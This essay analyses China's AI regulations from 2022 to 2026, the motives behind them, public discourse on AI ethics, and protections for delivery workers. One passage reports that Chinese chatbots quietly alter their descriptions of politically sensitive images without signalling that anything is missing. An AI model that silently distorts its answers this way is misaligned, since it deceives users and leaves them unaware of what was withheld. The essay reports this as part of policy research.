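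The fall in investment is just as hard to interpret. Pandemic lockdowns, a property slump and tension with the United States also frightened investors in those years. Beijing may even have intended some of the decline, since it wanted money to leave the consumer internet. Investment is also only an input to innovation, and companies can waste a great deal of it. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg named inefficient spending as a second danger to innovation.

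Their warning is also too vague to be proved wrong, because "may ultimately" gives no date or amount. A more precise version would predict that, relative to earlier trends, the number of new companies and products fell more after 2020 in the fields regulators targeted than in other fields. Beraja and colleagues made a similar comparison for police contracts, and the official software register they used could also provide data for this test.

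## Rules for algorithms and generative AI, and the motives behind them

Much of the party-state's power over companies rests on ordinary legislation. In 2019 the most important such law was the Cyber Security Law of 2017, and Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg thought its most worrying feature was its broad definitions. Article 31 counts as critical infrastructure any important industry where a failure or data leak might seriously endanger national security, people's livelihood or the public interest, and the State Council decides the exact scope. The term "network operator" is equally broad, and foreign lawyers thought it might cover ordinary companies as well as internet providers.

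Vaguely worded rules leave a lot to officials' discretion. Companies had to store personal and other "important data" in China and carry out a security assessment before sending any of it abroad, but they had no detailed guidelines for doing so. The authorities seemed to enforce the rules on users' consent through visits and meetings. A company can't tell from the text of such rules whether it is complying, so it depends on the goodwill of its inspectors.

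The two authors also noticed that China had modelled its data rules largely on the EU's but had done little to regulate what the government itself does with data.

They judged China's overall regulatory environment to be weak and expected this to affect digital ethics worldwide. That judgement is out of date where companies are concerned. Since 2021 China has issued binding rules that the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, counts among the first major attempts by any AI power to govern the technology.

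### Six sets of rules

China has no single AI law. The CAC and other authorities write separate rules for each technology as it appears, which lets them react faster, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

| Subject | In force from | Main duties of providers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Promote "mainstream" values, let users switch off personal recommendations, avoid unfair price differences between customers, protect workers who get their jobs from an algorithm |
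| Synthetic media, such as face swaps | 10 January 2023 | Check users' identities, label content that could mislead the public |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Keep banned political content out of the answers, use lawful training data |
| Labelling of AI-made content | 1 September 2025 | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data |
| Ethics review | 20 March 2026 | Submit research on certain high-risk technologies for review |
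| Human-like chatbots | 15 July 2026 | Protect users, especially minors, from emotional dependence |

The lawyer Jingyuan Shi lists these dates in *China and Asia Pacific* and adds that the authorities usually take less than a year from the first public draft to full application. They generally allow no grace period. For generative AI, they took only four months.

Providers also have to register. The law firm Haldanes describes two separate filing duties, one for certain kinds of algorithm and one for generative AI services. The filings are meant to show regulators, who once relied on visits and meetings, what is on the market.

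All six sets of rules are aimed mainly at those who develop AI or offer it to the public. The gap that Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg noticed in 2019 in rules on the government's own use of data largely remains.

### What internet users wrote about AI

*Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) examines what people were complaining about on WeChat and Zhihu before the rules came, which matters if public complaints influence the rules. WeChat is China's most popular social media app, where scholars, media and companies publish articles through public accounts. Zhihu is a question-and-answer forum with many programmers and students among its users.

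The two researchers searched posts up to the end of 2020 for "AI ethics" and "AI morality". After removing duplicates, plain news and very short posts, they had 395 articles from WeChat and 372 answers from Zhihu, three for each of 124 questions. They sorted the texts by hand, recording who had written each one, whether the writer saw mainly risks or benefits, and what the writer recommended. To make sure they applied the categories the same way, both first coded 20 texts from each platform and compared the results. They then seem to have taken one platform each, in which case some of the differences between the platforms may come from how each researcher coded the texts.

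On Zhihu, 38.7 percent of the answers focused on risks and 19.4 percent on benefits. On WeChat, 27.1 percent of the articles focused on risks and 7.1 percent on benefits, while most of the others were neutral or made no assessment. These results fit poorly with the common view that people in China are simply enthusiastic about digital technology.

Concerns varied depending on who was writing. Researchers wrote almost half of the WeChat articles, where the leading concerns were responsibility for system failures (18.1 percent), privacy (16.5 percent) and bias (16.1 percent). On Zhihu, where the general public wrote about two thirds of the answers, unemployment made up 11.7 percent of the concerns and privacy only 2.9 percent.

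The WeChat articles and Zhihu answers also proposed different remedies. Nearly two thirds of the WeChat articles made recommendations, most often for laws and standards. Only 14.2 percent of the Zhihu answers did, and their most common advice was to adapt, for instance by learning some programming. So the demand for regulation in this sample came mostly from scholars and other professionals. Few ordinary users asked the state for rules, although they were anxious about AI.

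When writers on WeChat discussed bias, they took nearly all their examples from abroad, such as Amazon's recruiting software. The only Chinese example was online platforms that charge customers different prices for the same thing, a practice the 2022 algorithm rules later restricted.

However, the study can't show that such posts caused the rules. Mao and Shi-Kupfer point out that their search terms missed discussions of specific applications, including recommendation algorithms, and that they don't know how the search engines chose the results. They also mention censorship and covert efforts to guide opinion on these platforms. A complaint about police cameras would be more likely to be removed than one about Amazon, so the sample probably understates criticism of the state.

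Their conclusion goes a little further than the data. They write that worries about jobs and inequality will put increasing pressure on the government, and they connect public concerns with the campaign against Alibaba and Tencent and with the Personal Information Protection Law of August 2021. Their best example of a causal link is from 2018, when internet users attacked the AI company Megvii over a video of a system that monitored pupils' faces and emotions, and the Ministry of Education afterwards announced that it intended to regulate AI in schools.

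They add that the new measures put no constraints on how the government can use AI. This slightly overstates the case, because the 2021 law has a section on state bodies that requires them to stay within their legal powers. But it also lets them collect data without notifying people if doing so would interfere with official duties, and that exception is broad for the police.

A later study suggests the divide between institutions and ordinary users persisted. Bei Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed 20,037 posts about AI ethics on the microblog Weibo from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions wrote about complying with the rules, while ordinary users expressed a range of emotions and were especially fond of satire.

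### Shi-Kupfer's later comments

It is unclear whether Shi-Kupfer has commented publicly on the 2022 and 2023 rules. MERICS's *Chinese Debates* lists reports she co-wrote between August 2023 and November 2025, on subjects such as food security, precarious work and online spaces for debate, but none of the titles mentions AI rules. Her earlier work implies that the rules would serve several motives at once and leave officials plenty of discretion, but this is an inference, not a view she is known to have expressed about them.

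More recently, she has written about Chinese fears of AI in her introduction to Tao's essay in the newsletter Sinification. She writes that Chinese officials, scholars and entrepreneurs have all raised concerns, and that some entrepreneurs signed the international open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause in training advanced AI. On Zhihu, people discuss AI turning against humans, and a few imagine it as a kind of salvation from a morally degenerate society.

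Tao himself fears that a ruler who wants absolute loyalty would no longer need ideological education or threats of violence, because a tiny implanted chip would be enough. Shi-Kupfer calls the essay courageous. She thinks it was helped to survive censorship by Tao's skill at "edge-ball", a Chinese expression taken from table tennis for playing as close to the permitted limit as possible. He relies mostly on foreign examples, including Nazi Germany, so he never has to accuse the party. Her other explanation, that the authorities are watching the reactions, is a guess that only evidence from inside the censorship system could confirm.

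Tao plays edge-ball at his own risk, with sentences he writes himself. A company can't do the same with a chatbot, because it is responsible for whatever the model writes to millions of users and can't predict what they will ask.

### What each motive predicts

Controlling information, growing the industry and responding to public complaints are motives that could each explain the rules. Telling them apart requires working out what the rules would look like if each were the only motive.

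If control of information were the only motive, the heaviest duties would fall on services that can spread opinions, and the authorities would make concessions on political content last. They would have little reason to regulate how an app sets delivery times. A government that cared only about growth would drop expensive duties once companies objected, and would leave research alone. If officials were mainly responding to complaints, the rules would address what had angered people, even if this hurt companies and did nothing for censorship.

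The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and the final text on 10 July. Irene Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, quotes the clause that got the most attention, under which AI-generated content "shall embody the Core Socialist Values" and must not incite subversion or separatism. The final text kept the requirement to embody these values and the list of banned content.

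Most of the changes eased requirements that would have been expensive to meet. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer can guarantee because language models produce likely text and cannot reliably check it. The final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy. Under the draft, a company whose model produced banned content had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. The final version still mentions retraining but sets no deadline. It also drops the draft's own scale of fines and exempts companies and research institutes that don't offer their models to the public. The draft required security assessments for every public service, but the final version requires them only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people.

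This pattern fits a combination of two motives, control and growth. The authorities made concessions on cost but kept the core political requirements, and even the narrower assessment duty applies where a government trying to control information would want it. Public complaints explain very little of the difference between the two texts.

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Angela Zhang puts more weight on growth. She thinks the generative AI measures and various local AI laws offer "little protective value" to the public but are useful as signals. Companies and officials can learn from a law that the leadership backs an industry, which can help them coordinate even if nobody enforces the law's restrictions. In a shorter article, *Chinese regulators give AI firms a helping hand* (2023), she argues that the government is trying to boost the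 industry.

Her reading explains the softening well. It is less convincing on political content, where companies must do substantial work to comply. A Chinese technical standard of February 2024 tells providers to keep one bank of at least 500 questions that their models should refuse to answer and another of at least 500 that they should not refuse. In a test using at least 300 random questions from each bank, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. The limit on wrongful refusals is the more interesting, because a company that cared only about staying out of trouble would build a chatbot that refuses anything doubtful, which would be of little use to customers.

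Chatbots also censor by altering their answers, not just by refusing to give them. Fergus Ryan, who worked on the ASPI report on AI in policing and the courts, said in CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) that Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot change how they describe politically sensitive images. Unlike a refusal, an altered description doesn't alert users that something is missing. AI also helps censor what people write themselves. Nathan Law's *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) describes a system that covers both public and private communication.

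### Delivery workers

The argument that public complaints motivated regulation rests mainly on the earlier rules for recommendation algorithms. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food delivery riders, whose apps kept shortening the time allowed for each trip. Riders ran red lights to avoid penalties, and their faster trips made the shorter times look realistic in the software's data. The article spread widely online.

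Article 20 of the 2022 rules addresses this complaint. It requires platforms that use algorithms to assign work to protect workers' rights to pay and rest, and to improve how their software distributes orders and sets pay, working hours, rewards and penalties. Control of information can't explain this requirement, because delivery schedules don't express opinions. The pursuit of growth doesn't easily explain it either, since slower deliveries cost the platforms money. Angela Zhang's judgment that the rules have little protective value concerns the later generative AI rules, so it doesn't settle whether Article 20 protects workers. However, Article 20 sets no minimum delivery time or pay, so its effect depends on how inspectors interpret it.

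In February 2021 the Beijing police detained Chen Guojiang, who ran an informal network of riders, and within a year the government had adopted rules on some of the grievances that riders like him had raised. The party-state seems willing to act on a complaint but unwilling to let the people who complain organize. This partly supports the sceptical view that the party was only protecting itself from angry workers. But if every concession to the public counts as control, the control motive again explains everything. It is more useful to say that complaints helped decide what the rules cover, while the party decided who could press those complaints and how.

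That would also explain why the rules leave out other subjects. Complaints about prices and delivery times concern companies. No comparable rule lets people switch off an algorithm that the police use.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, would probably distrust any attempt to find a single motive behind the rules. His *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) stresses how many actors shape them, including ministries, scholars, journalists and companies. For example, the CAC published the April draft of the generative AI measures alone, but seven authorities signed the final text, including the National Development and Reform Commission and the ministries for science and industry. The measures may have softened because officials responsible for growth had joined those responsible for content, without anyone at the top changing their mind.

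This supports Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg's view that the party-state has conflicting interests. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Sheehan and Scott Singer argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels confident about its economy and technology, and relaxes it when it feels that it is falling behind. China was falling behind in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The three new sets of rules since DeepSeek's success in early 2025 fit the claim that Beijing tightens control when it is confident, but three cases are few and the rules vary considerably in strictness.

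### Has safety become a separate motive?

Two of the 2026 measures, on human-like chatbots and on ethics review, might point to a fear of the technology itself, which none of the three motives includes. Human-like chatbots are a risk to lonely users and children whatever their politics. Nik Roeingh's *Love, Simulated* (2026) describes AI companions, built for emotionally intense conversation, as a new mass phenomenon. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours and have a human take over when someone talked of suicide. Ethics review applies to research, often long before there is a product that could spread an opinion.

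The first of these looks like consumer protection and could have come about in the same way as the article on delivery workers. The evidence from 2026 on fear of losing control over AI is mixed. Rhein-Zeitung's *China kritisiert Warnung von Techbossen vor KI-Entwicklung* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against spreading threat scenarios in September, after several heads of American AI companies had proposed slowing down. The state newspaper Global Times saw the debate mainly as an attempt to contain China's AI industry, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *China will mit KI mächtiger werden* (2026). Liza Lin's *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (2026) says that people in China regard loss of control as a purely American problem and that Chinese developers dismiss the warnings as hypocrisy.

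These reactions are weaker evidence than they seem. Beijing would be unlikely to welcome a call to slow down from its main competitors even if it shared their fears. Two months earlier, President Xi had called for more control over the use of AI and more open access to it, according to Lercher (2026, *Chinas Staatschef Xi fordert Kontrolle und Offenheit bei KI-Wettstreit mit den USA*). China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a non-binding document from 2024 that a standards committee revised in 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks. And the entrepreneurs who signed the 2023 open letter were not Americans.

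The word "safety" is ambiguous here, as "security" is in the Cyber Security Law. Ryan and colleagues titled the introduction to their report "From AI safety to political control". Pejakovic (2026), in *Jetzt hat sogar China Angst vor KI*, contrasts American executives who warn of human extinction with party officials who worry about keeping power. An official who fears that AI could weaken the party may well support strict testing, but the motive would be political control.

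Better evidence would be a decision that hurts the industry and does nothing for censorship, such as stopping a Chinese company from training or releasing a model because of what it can do. Of the six sets of rules, the one on ethics review comes closest to providing for such a decision. It has been in force since March 2026, and its first refusals, if there are any, will show whether reviewers are willing to hold back a project that Beijing wants for economic reasons.
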